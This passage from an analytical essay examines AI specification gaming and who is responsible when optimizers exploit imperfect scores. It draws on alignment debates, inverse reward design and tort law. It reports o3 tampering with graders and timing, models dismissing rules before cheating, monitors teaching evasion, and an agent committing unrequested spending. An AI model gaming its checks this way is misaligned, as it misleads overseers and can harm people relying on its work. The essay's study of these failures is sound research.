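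Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, had already raised this objection in 2013 against an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. His essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" grants that a superintelligence would understand its makers, perhaps better than they understand themselves. But programmers have to write the system's goals while it is still too weak to help them, and it will later use its understanding to pursue whatever goals they wrote. They could tell it to adopt better goals once it is clever enough to know what "better" means, but they would have to code that instruction too, with criteria that might be slightly wrong. Bensinger wrote that finding code that made a system care about their real intentions would mean they had solved the problem rather than avoided it.

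Loosemore argued that an AI so incoherent about happiness would be incoherent about everything else, including how to outwit people who tried to switch it off. He complained that Bensinger had answered a different argument, that an AI too stupid to understand "be friendly" would be too stupid to be dangerous. Bensinger's point still holds, because an AI can pursue a bad goal consistently without being incoherent. Loosemore had a stronger point when he asked whether anyone would build an AI around one brittle goal statement. Today's language models are large neural networks whose behaviour reflects many weak influences, which makes them closer to his swarm than to the logical AI he attacked. But developers then train many of these models against a single score, which reintroduces the brittleness.

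### What language models changed

Matthew Barnett reopened the dispute in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. He argued that MIRI had expected two separate difficulties: writing down what people value, and getting an AI to care about it. He thought GPT-4 had made the first look much easier, because it generally gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what users meant instead of what they literally said.

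Barnett's claim was about a function that people can consult, which takes a description of an outcome and rates how good it is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. This is a stronger claim than that an AI understands human values, since an AI that understands them might lie about them or say nothing. He pointed to a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene pretty realistic as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically on such a task.

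MIRI's researchers thought *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* had misread them. In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes them harder to get into an AI's preferences, whatever its predictive model contains. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine were possible but don't help with what makes it impossible. Soares pointed out that the abstract of his paper on value learning had warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them.

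Barnett replied that they had misread him too, since his post said explicitly that MIRI had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. Bensinger accepted that a function people could consult was something different, but said MIRI had never considered it an important part of the problem. Barnett answered by quoting an Arbital passage, which says that a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value "probably solves the whole problem." A year later he regretted his careless wording and restated his point, which was that many people had feared a general AI would rigidly follow a flawed goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend.

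Both sides can find support in the history. The Arbital passage suggests that specifying value looked like a large part of the problem. But Barnett also quotes a MIRI research agenda that says it is not enough for a system to figure out the intended goals. The agenda gives the example of humans, who do not give up contraceptives when they learn what natural selection "intended" sex for.

The more useful disagreement in the comments on Barnett's post was over why preferences might be harder to instil than knowledge. A commenter defending MIRI's view argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, and training on either will tend to correct it, but a system with the wrong preferences can still make perfect predictions in both fields. Another commenter objected that trainers can penalize whatever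 they choose, so they can correct bad behaviour just as they correct bad predictions. The reply was that a system with an unrelated goal might behave well because it has worked out that doing so serves that goal. It would earn the same reward as a system that shared the trainers' aims, so training could not distinguish between them.

That reply concerns a hidden goal in a system whose score is right. Exploits are a more immediate problem because the score itself is wrong in some cases. Training still corrects the system's behavior, but it penalizes the intended solution when an exploit would score higher.

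| | Can the system represent the intent? | Will the intent govern what it does? | Will it hold when the score pays for something else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | Yes, if it is intelligent enough to be dangerous. | Yes. It would rebuild itself if its design said otherwise. | Yes. Many weak constraints would outweigh one bad goal. |
| Bensinger | Yes, though perhaps too late to help its programmers. | Only if the programmers find a way to build this in. | No, if maximizing the score is what it values. |
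| Barnett | Yes. Language models can already state it in a form people can use. | In practice language models usually follow it, but making an AI care about it is a separate problem. | His evidence about GPT-4 does not settle this. |

### Inverse reward design

A system can also treat the specification as evidence of what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into an algorithm. In its example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward doesn't mention it. If the robot later meets lava and optimizes her reward literally, it drives in. The algorithm instead infers what Alice might have wanted, given that she wrote her reward for a world without lava.

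A route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as how many squares of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. The reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, which gives *w*ᵀφ(ξ). Write *w̃* for the weights Alice wrote, *w*\* for the ones she really wants, and *M̃* for the training world she had in mind. The algorithm assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in that world:

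P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β · E[*w*\*ᵀφ(ξ)]).

The expectation covers the routes that Alice would expect the robot to take in the training world if it followed *w̃*. The number β says how good a designer she is. If β is zero, her choice reveals nothing, and if it is large, she almost always picks one of the best rewards available. Bayes' rule then turns this model of Alice round, to give the probability that any candidate *w* is what she wants:

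P(*w* = *w*\* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β · *w*ᵀφ̃) / *Z*(*w*).

Here P(*w*) is the robot's prior belief about *w*, and φ̃ is the average feature values that following *w̃* would produce in the training world. *Z*(*w*) adds up the exponential term over every reward Alice could have written. Dividing by it stops the robot from favouring candidates that would make any behaviour look good.

The training world contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whichever reward Alice writes. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero and drops out of the calculation. The robot learns that Alice dislikes grass, because her reward led to routes that avoid it. But if its prior treats lava separately from the other terrain, her not mentioning lava leaves it exactly as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

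Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes 5 steps and crosses two squares of lava, while a detour takes 9 steps. The robot assigns a 10 percent chance to each lava square costing another 10.

| Route | Value if lava is harmless | Value if lava is harmful | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
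| Through the lava | 15 | −5 | 13 | −5 |
| Detour | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A robot that maximizes expected value goes through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample plausible reward weights and choose the route whose worst value across the sample was highest, in this case the detour. Letting the worst weights vary from step to step worked better than fixing one set for the whole journey, because no single sampled set then had to assign low reward to every kind of terrain. The planner also needs a reference point for comparing rewards, and the average features from the training world worked best.

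The same reasoning applies to a simple kind of exploit. Suppose the robot has two sensors that always agree in training, and Alice's reward relies on one of them. A reward that relied on the other would have produced identical behaviour, so the robot assigns the two rewards equal probability. When one sensor identifies a square as the target and the other identifies it as grass, the robot avoids that square and heads for a target on which the sensors agree.

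In grid worlds where the robot could directly detect each kind of terrain, the method avoided lava reliably. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then removed the lava detector, leaving the robot with only 50 raw measurements for each square. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 5 percent lava. The method did nearly as well when Alice's reward depended directly on the raw measurements. It did worse when her reward used a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier might label lava as a target before the robot began to reason about it.

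Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the two sensors to the boat race, where points went with winning in the game the designers had in mind but later stopped doing so. The boat race also shows an important limit of the method, because OpenAI's boat found the lagoon in the very game for which OpenAI had accepted the score. If the algorithm takes that game as the training world and assumes an effective optimizer, φ̃ describes circling in the lagoon, and the formula treats circling as evidence of what OpenAI wanted. To avoid this, someone has to tell the algorithm which behaviour the designers expected. That information is much easier to supply than a list of exploits, but it does not come from the reward itself. A language model could perhaps supply it from what it has learned about the purpose of boat races.

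The method also needs a realistic model of the designer's mistakes. The model used here assumes that Alice's errors are random and that worse rewards are less likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic mistakes to later work, but if Yudkowsky is right that designers search mainly among options they would like, their mistakes are systematic. The prior must also include something close to the true reward. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so if no combination of the robot's features expresses what Alice wants, more evidence won't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that knows terrain only by its red, green and blue colour values. No weighted sum of those values is likely to match her preferences. Worst-case planning also avoids everything unfamiliar, including things Alice would want, such as a giant pot of gold.

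They expected progress to come from asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that asks the designer to compare possible rewards and picks the questions whose answers should be most informative. The system substantially outperformed the original method in test environments. It could also infer complicated rewards from questions about simple ones, which eases the problem of the prior a little.

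Inverse reward design supports Bensinger's point that intelligence alone does not make a system act on what its designers intended. The robot acts on its best guess about what Alice wants because the programmers built a planner that uses that guess. A language model that developers train to maximize a score has no such planner, so experiments are needed to find out whether it acts on what it knows about their intentions.

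### What o3 said about its exploits

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published evidence on this in June 2025 in "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking". METR tested OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on two suites of tasks. It found exploits in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, which consists mostly of software tasks, and in about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench problem, it found them in every run. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster, but instead it found the correct answer that the grader had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

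METR then asked o3 whether this sort of behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no ten times out of ten. So the model could represent the intent well enough to recognise that it had gone against it, which counts against the expectation that understanding would be sufficient. Bensinger's title describes the result quite well, although o3 is far from the superintelligence he had in mind.

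Questioning a model afterwards doesn't show what it was taking into account while it worked. Someone who parks in a hurry may readily agree that the car is blocking a gate, without having thought about the gate while parking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) partly addresses this problem with written reasoning from models playing games. In the published examples, models acknowledge the rules before breaking them and explicitly dismiss the legitimate alternatives. Because these examples were selected, they can't show how often models reason like this, but they do show that models sometimes state a rule clearly before using an exploit that breaks it. A model that has used an exploit once almost always uses it again in the same run.

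In METR's tests, o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench but generally could not on HCAST. The low exploit rate on HCAST may therefore mean that the model kept to the intended solution, or that it had less chance of finding an exploit. An exploit rate depends on both a model's ability to find exploits and its inclination to use them, so only cases where the model found an exploit and declined to use it show that it followed the designer's intent.

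The optimistic argument counts knowledge of the designer's wishes as a benefit of capability, but it leaves out that more capable systems can also work out how they are graded, which can even make matters worse. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how well models understood the evaluator of a coding task, separately from whether they exploited it. Both the understanding and the exploits appeared only above a certain model size, and visible exploits appeared only in models that also understood the evaluator. Training models to follow instructions and to please human raters seemed to strengthen this understanding, while safety training partly stopped it from leading to exploits.

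### Training models to keep to the intent

If o3 knew the intent and still went against it, developers need to change what the model does with its knowledge. An obvious method is to penalize exploits that a monitor detects during training, but the monitor is a second specification that training can also exploit. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested this method in three environments where models learned exploits without any prompting or preparation. Monitors that gave a strong signal could suppress the exploits, but they also carried a greater risk of teaching the model to evade detection.

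Giving models easier problems also reduced exploits, with or without a monitor. This fits the results of *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which studied a pattern of activity inside three models that corresponds to a task going badly. The paper extracted this pattern from everyday stories unrelated to exploits. On very hard or impossible coding tasks, the pattern grew stronger over the turns before a model cheated. Reducing it moderately made one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less. Reducing it further made the model treat failing tests as passing, so it could no longer tell that the task was going badly. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure.

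These experiments suggest that the same model may follow the designer's intent on tasks it can do and abandon that intent on tasks it can't. A designer who sees a model interpret ordinary requests sensibly, as Barnett did with GPT-4, therefore learns rather little about what the model will do when an honest attempt would fail and an exploit is available.

Other researchers have tried to change the training itself. *IR³* (2026), which uses an idea close to inverse reward design, estimates the reward that a trained model seems to be pursuing and separates the part that reflects the intended task from the part that reflects exploits. Developers can then retrain the model on the clean part alone, penalize or cap the exploit part, or teach the model from its own clean answers. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language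 Models*, found that the changes training makes to a model shift direction much more in runs that end in exploits than in clean runs. Restricting training to directions taken from a clean run delayed exploits on mathematical reasoning and preserved more of the model's performance, but a delay may not be enough for a developer who plans to train for longer.

Both methods need a trustworthy example of clean behaviour, much as inverse reward design needs information about which world Alice had in mind. The designer still has to supply some information about the intent, though far less than a list of exploits. That information may not need to be perfect. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that systems which follow instructions safely can tolerate more error in their motivations than systems which pursue long-term goals of their own. Their most important motivation is to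 reject options for going rogue, and a system could have that motivation while getting many finer points of human values wrong.

On balance, o3's ten answers strengthen the case for blaming designers. A designer who relies on a model's good sense needs evidence that the model will use it when the score rewards something else, and METR's results give a reason to doubt that it will. The results also weaken the excuse that nobody could have listed the exploit, because a model that can recognise an exploit after a run can probably recognise many of them in a description beforehand, if the designer asks.

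## The argument that designers stay answerable because the kind of failure is foreseeable

One view is that designers are answerable for deciding to run a strong optimizer on a score they knew to be imperfect. On this view, even if nobody could have predicted the specific exploit, the designers knew that such searches often end in some exploit, and that was reason enough to take precautions or hold back.

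### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the opposing view in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what happens while a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is. Responsibility depends on control, and operators have control because they can learn from the manual what the machine will do.

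Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system uses reinforcement learning to cut waiting times in an office tower. It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that it could neither predict nor control what the lifts did, because they had adjusted their own parameters to the building's traffic. In another example, a pet robot discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Matthias adds that a system which learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, so they aren't merely product flaws. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

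The lift example supports the manufacturer less than it seems to. Matthias allows that someone might prove mathematically that the lifts will eventually reach the lowest *overall* waiting time. But a designer who chose that target could have worked out that the total can be low even if one person waits a very long time. If stranding one person for 1,800 seconds saves 1,000 other passengers five seconds each, the total falls by 3,200 seconds. Nobody could have predicted that the executive would be the one stranded, or on which day, but the designer could have predicted this kind of failure from the specification and guarded against it by limiting how long any one person waits.

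Matthias comes close to this reply in a footnote. He grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell, but for people who think designers stay answerable, the decision to sell is the main point.

### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

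When a machine goes wrong, people ordinarily trace the error back to its designers, owners or controllers. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes Matthias's argument as a challenge to this strategy. The reply is to trace further back, from the machine's unpredicted action to the decision to build it, train it or put it to work. We treat drunk drivers this way because, although they may have had little control over the car when it crashed, they controlled whether to drink before driving. If Fischer and Tognazzini are right, the person making the earlier choice need only have foreseen the kind of harm.

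Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, compares AI systems to animals. An animal acts on its own to some extent, but people who use one as an instrument remain responsible for what it does. Köhler was answering the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks that people and AI systems act together, with the people in charge. Nyholm compares this to an adult robbing a bank with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible. Nyholm likewise holds a company responsible for its self-driving cars when it monitors them and keeps updating them to suit its preferences. Köhler accepts these verdicts and rejects only the idea that a person and such a machine act together. On both accounts, a system's independence does not free its makers of responsibility for what it does.

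Tracing succeeds only if the earlier choice was itself at fault, and sometimes it wasn't. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a case in which everyone involved does what they reasonably can to foresee failures, and the weapon still makes an indiscriminate attack. We can trace the attack to the decision to field an unpredictable weapon, but whether that decision was reckless depends on how likely such an attack was, how much harm it would do and what the weapon was for.

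Matthias's worry has reappeared with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers a case where a user gives an agent a lawful objective and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it. The user did not intend the crime and the developer could not predict it. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe an agent that is asked for a report on market trends and creates further agents to copy protected material. They argue that the system's autonomy then shields the people behind it. They propose another form of tracing, in which courts examine the system's observable features, such as its safety architecture, as evidence of the care those people took. Even Matthias now seems to look to the people with the power to decide, since he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies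 like Google and Apple.

### How courts choose the level of description

The argument then depends on how broadly to describe the failure the designer should have foreseen. English and Scottish judges faced this problem in two 1963 cases, both involving explosions.

The first case was *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp in to explore. The younger tripped over the lamp and knocked it into the hole, where escaping paraffin turned to vapour and exploded. He fell in and was severely burned. Experts agreed that nobody would have expected a lamp to explode like this, and the Scottish courts had rejected his claim for that reason. All five Law Lords decided in his favour.

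Lord Reid reasoned that the lamp was a known source of danger, so its unpredictable behaviour was no defence. Lord Guest did not regard burning paraffin vapour and burning liquid paraffin as two types of accident. It did not seem right to Lord Jenkins that a boy who upset a lamp over himself could recover damages if his clothes caught fire but not if the lamp blew up in his face. Lord Pearce thought it unfair to demand much precision from an injured person because "the facets of misadventure are innumerable". In the argument from search, the same fact is a reason to excuse designers, but Lord Pearce took it as a reason not to require a list of possible accidents at all.

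The England and Wales Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in the second case, *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (decided in 1963, reported in 1964). A factory hardened metal parts in baths of molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Somebody knocked a loose asbestos-cement cover into one of the baths. Nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the people standing nearby, including Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. Later experiments showed that the cement always produced steam at such temperatures. Nobody had suspected this, although factories in England and the United States had used these covers for more than twenty years.

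Doughty's lawyer relied on *Hughes*. Everyone knew that hot liquid might splash out of the bath and burn someone, so he argued that the eruption was just a larger version of the same accident. The judges disagreed, because a splash would have travelled only about a foot and come from an object hitting the surface, while the eruption came from a chemical change beneath it.

Both claimants suffered burns, and both courts accepted the rule from *The Wagon Mound*, a 1961 decision, that the damage must be of a kind a reasonable person should have foreseen. Describing the accident differently could have reversed either result. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, a law review note, the Post Office's lawyer argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind from anything one would expect of a small naked flame. Doughty's accident could likewise be described as an unforeseeable eruption or as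 a foreseeable escape of hot liquid.

The judges chose between these descriptions by first asking what had made the defendant's conduct careless. Leaving the manhole unguarded was careless because a child might fall in or get burned, and that is what happened. Knocking the cover into the bath was careless, if at all, because the liquid might splash someone, and no splash hurt anyone. So the relevant kind of accident is the one the missing precaution would have guarded against. Miller's doctor, who did not check for allergies, is at fault for the same reason.

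This gives some guidance but doesn't settle every case. According to a summary of *Doughty v Turner Ltd*, the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, doubted the decision in 2004. The factory could also have discovered the danger by dropping a cover into a bath and waiting two minutes. It was excused because, after twenty years of apparently safe use, it had no reason to try.

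The trial judge had reasoned that everyone knew some substances explode in such heat, so the factory should have kept out anything that could. Lord Justice Diplock replied that the factory would then be liable however carefully it had checked a material, because the explosion would itself prove that the material could explode. Such a duty amounts to strict liability, which means liability without fault.

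### The two cases applied to one exploit

Imagine a developer trains a coding agent with a grader like the one in METR's test of o3, and the agent learns to return stored answers and interfere with the timing, as o3 did. A hospital asks the agent to speed up a program that calculates drug doses. The new program passes its tests by returning stored answers, then gives the wrong dose to a patient the tests did not cover.

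This looks like *Hughes*. The danger came from a score that the agent could tamper with, and people who train such systems know about that danger. The exact trick was a surprise, as the exploding vapour was in *Hughes*. The designers did not keep the answers and the clock out of the agent's reach, a precaution meant to prevent false passes.

Now suppose that the developer did put the grader on a separate machine, but the agent altered the score through an undiscovered flaw in the memory chips. The developer can argue that everyone trusted this barrier, as the factory trusted its cement covers. The patient's lawyer can answer, as Doughty's did, that this is only another form of tampering. That answer is better here than it was in 1963. An optimizer tries many things and keeps whatever raises the score, so it might well find an unknown weakness in a barrier, whereas the factory was not searching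 for materials that explode. But if the same answer works against every developer, even the most careful one is liable, which was Diplock's objection.

| | Known danger | What nobody foresaw | Missing precaution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hughes* | Lighted lamps and an open hole within reach of children | Paraffin vapour exploding | A guard, or a closed manhole | Liable |
| *Doughty* | Splashes of molten cyanide | Cement producing steam | None connected with the eruption | Not liable |
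| Grader within the agent's reach | Tampering with the score | The particular trick | Separating the grader from the agent | Probably liable |
| Grader on a separate machine | Tampering with the score | A flaw in the chips | None that anyone knew of | Open to argument |

### What developers and users can foresee

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that existing American law can handle such cases if courts describe them broadly. She divides AI risks into misuse, malfunction and alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than those people gave it. Misuse and malfunction fit familiar rules. Alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, since experts keep warning of them, but it is extremely hard to foresee which one will occur. Lior thinks it fair to judge AI companies by whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable, because they sell the technology knowing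 that the problem is inherent in it. She also thinks that narrower descriptions would let companies escape liability altogether, leaving them too little reason to be careful.

The point about knowledge is persuasive. Knowledge separates AI developers from the factory in *Doughty*, where nobody had heard of a cover exploding. But Lior also cites the well-known story of an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips as evidence that catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable. Developers can't work out which precautions to take from a class of harm that runs from a faked timing test to the end of the world. The judges in *Hughes* considered a much narrower class, burns from a lamp, rather than accidents to children in general.

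Defining the kind of failure broadly causes fewer problems at some stages of a lawsuit than at others. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused the harm directly enough. American courts consider foreseeability at each stage. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that a system's opacity results from choices its developers made, often to gain accuracy or efficiency at the expense of predictability. It concludes that courts should readily accept that developers owe a duty, but keep examining the facts closely on breach and causation. Under this approach, a developer has a duty to take care if the kind of failure is foreseeable, but the claimant must still show that the developer failed to do so.

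Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that we predict other people by imagining what they think and want, and that this works badly for AI. A person running a vending machine would not stock it with tungsten cubes, as Anthropic's model Claude did in an experiment. Researchers found that an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves was actually recognising snow. Rane concludes that ordinary users should not have to foresee such behaviour. Even a system's creators may be unable to explain a particular crash, but they know to expect surprises, and they have the time, computing power and access to study how their system tends to behave.

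If the law blames people for what they could foresee, a company may be safer not investigating, because investigation would let it foresee more. Rane would remove this advantage by making investigation a duty. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is unpredictable, and developers could rebut this by publishing analyses of how their models behave or by having independent testers examine the models in realistic uses. Reasonable care would then include searching for exploits before release, and designers would answer for what a proper search would have found, whether or not they searched.

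Rane's contrast between creators and users is a matter of degree, though. A programmer who has watched a coding agent fake its tests several times can foresee that it may do so again. Often both the developer and the user could have foreseen the kind of failure, and a court then has to decide how much each should pay.

Yao (2026) makes this objection in *Acting with AI*. Yao accepts that describing alignment failures as a class helps to establish some duty of care, but argues that it does not divide fault between several parties. In one of Yao's cases, taken from a *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000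 euros to attend. Buying a sponsorship is an effective way into Davos, so the agent's choice served the objective as written. But Heyneman wrote that objective and somebody else built the agent, and either could have known that a vague request might lead to a large, unexpected expense.

Yao would settle such cases by examining a log of the interaction. He would check whether a person set the overall objective, whether a chain of smaller goals connects it to the harmful step, and whether the user's permissions covered that step. He would also check whether the agent did something irreversible, legally significant or otherwise high-risk without asking for confirmation. In the Davos case the user set the goal and the agent chose the means, much as an independent contractor would. Yao would therefore put liability mainly on whoever let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or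 a confirmation step. The user would share liability if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to pay. Missing or selective logs would count against the company that controlled them.

The comparison with contractors is only partly apt. Someone who hires a careless contractor can usually leave the contractor to pay, but an AI agent has no money, so Yao would make the developer or deployer pay instead. This may be good policy, but it doesn't follow from the comparison, and no court has tested the scheme. California lawmakers have at least closed the simplest version of Matthias's gap. Yao notes that the state's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence.

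### Liability that does not depend on fault

The law professor Gabriel Weil would accept for advanced AI the result that Diplock rejected for furnaces. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that courts should treat training and deploying such systems as abnormally dangerous activities, as American law already treats blasting with explosives. People who blast must pay for the damage even if they were careful, because care does not remove the danger. The case for treating AI similarly is that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced system reliably do what its designers want, so a victim may be unable to name any reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm.

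Suppose an exploit would cause $50 million in harm, and the developer can pay for one or two audits before release.

| Audits | Cost of audits | Chance of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $5 million |
| One | $1 million | 4% | $2 million |
| Two | $2 million | 3% | $1.5 million |

Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The first audit costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent. The second prevents only $0.5 million, so skipping it is reasonable. A developer who pays for one audit has been careful and owes nothing if the exploit happens anyway, so the victims bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm.

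Under strict liability the developer bears the loss, and still has no reason to buy the second audit but may have a reason not to release the system. If the release would earn $2.5 million before these costs, the developer gains $1.5 million under negligence and expects to lose $0.5 million under strict liability. Courts in negligence cases tend to ask whether the defendant took particular precautions, and rarely whether the defendant should have undertaken the activity at all. Strict liability therefore affects the decision to run a strong optimizer on an imperfect specification more directly.

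Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities still requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, although nobody has to prove carelessness. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. The common-use condition may exclude most everyday AI products, but only a few companies train the most powerful models.

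The European Union already has no-fault liability for defective products, and its 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly extends it to software, including AI systems. A claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

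Manufacturers keep the development-risk defence, which frees them from liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period starts at the product's release and lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example by supplying updates. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer knew. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances.

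Matthias's lift maker could hardly use the defence on the ground that its engineers never thought of stranded executives. But the directive leaves room for dispute about what the defect is. If it is one particular exploit, the developer in the flawed-chip example has a good argument that nobody could have discovered it, but researchers have known for decades about the broader defect, a system's tendency to exploit its score. The directive's preamble supports the broader description, since it states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Courts will have to decide how much of the defence remains for AI. The directive also covers only certain losses, chiefly injury, property damage and loss of data, which would not have included Heyneman's bill.

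### Planning for losses nobody can describe

Economists have asked a similar question about contracts. A company that orders research cannot describe an invention that doesn't yet exist, and many economists thought such gaps explained why real contracts fall short of ideal ones. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that these gaps need not matter as long as the parties can forecast their possible payoffs and the probability of each. The parties can agree now on what should happen for each combination of payoffs and fill in the physical details later, once they can describe them. The contract includes rules that make it in each party's interest to report those details truthfully.

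Suppose a company and an AI developer can't list the ways a purchasing agent might overspend, but they expect a 5 percent chance each year of losing about $1 million. The developer can agree to bear the loss in return for an extra $50,000 a year, and it then has a reason to install a spending cap. This arrangement is much simpler than the ones in Maskin and Tirole's proof, but it too requires the parties to know only how likely and how large the loss is, not what would cause it. The example weakens the claim that designers can do nothing about an exploit they can't describe.

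The theorem has conditions that exploits may break. It holds generally if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, or, failing that, if they are risk-averse. Hart and Moore replied the same year, in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, that a contract may achieve little in a sufficiently complex setting when the parties can't rule out renegotiation. Two other conditions are more immediate problems for AI. The parties must be able to recognise a loss when it happens, and an agent that alters its own tests may hide it. They must also have a realistic idea of how large the losses could be, which is harder for a new and powerful system than for a purchasing agent with a company card. A contract between two companies also does nothing for an injured patient who didn't sign it.

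### Whether foreseeability still separates careful designers from careless ones

If every strong optimizer with an imperfect score will find some exploit, careful and careless designers alike can foresee that one will occur. Foreseeability at that level can't distinguish them, but it is still a reason for all of them to take care. Drivers have to take care because everyone who drives can foresee that drivers cause accidents, and courts tell good drivers from bad ones by what they did about that risk.

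The kind of exploit can reveal more about a designer's carelessness than the fact that one occurred. In an invented example, 99 percent of careless designers and 90 percent of careful ones see at least one exploit in their systems during a year of heavy use, so careless designers are only 1.1 times as likely to see one. But if 60 percent of the careless and 5 percent of the careful see an exploit that a week of testing would have revealed, careless designers are 12 times as likely to see one of that kind. Liability should therefore depend on whether a reasonable search would have found the exploit or a standard barrier would have stopped it. That judgment should rest on what people knew beforehand, because hindsight makes almost any search look obvious.

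Foreseeability also comes in degrees. In *Hughes*, Lord Jenkins quoted an earlier judge, Lord Atkin, who held that an injury must be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate, not just remotely possible. A designer can know that exploits are likely but have good reason to expect only harmless ones, as OpenAI did when it trained a boat in a video game. Another may know that exploits are equally likely in a system that controls payments or drug doses. Both foresee the same kind of failure, but they foresee different harm and so owe different precautions. The view that blame moves to the decision to run the optimizer is more convincing when it takes these differences into account than when it treats every such decision as reckless.

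Some cases remain in which the designer limited what the system could affect, tested it properly, and had good reason to run it, but someone still got hurt. Diplock would have found no negligence there, and it is hard to see what the designer should feel guilty about. But Matthias himself distinguishes between holding a person responsible in the sense that they are a fair target for resentment and in the sense that they should be able to explain, when asked, what they intended and believed. A careful designer can owe that explanation without deserving resentment, and under strict liability may owe compensation as well. Matthias's gap is real if responsibility means only blame, but much smaller if it includes having to explain why the system was worth running, what the designer did to limit the harm, and who was to pay if that was not enough.

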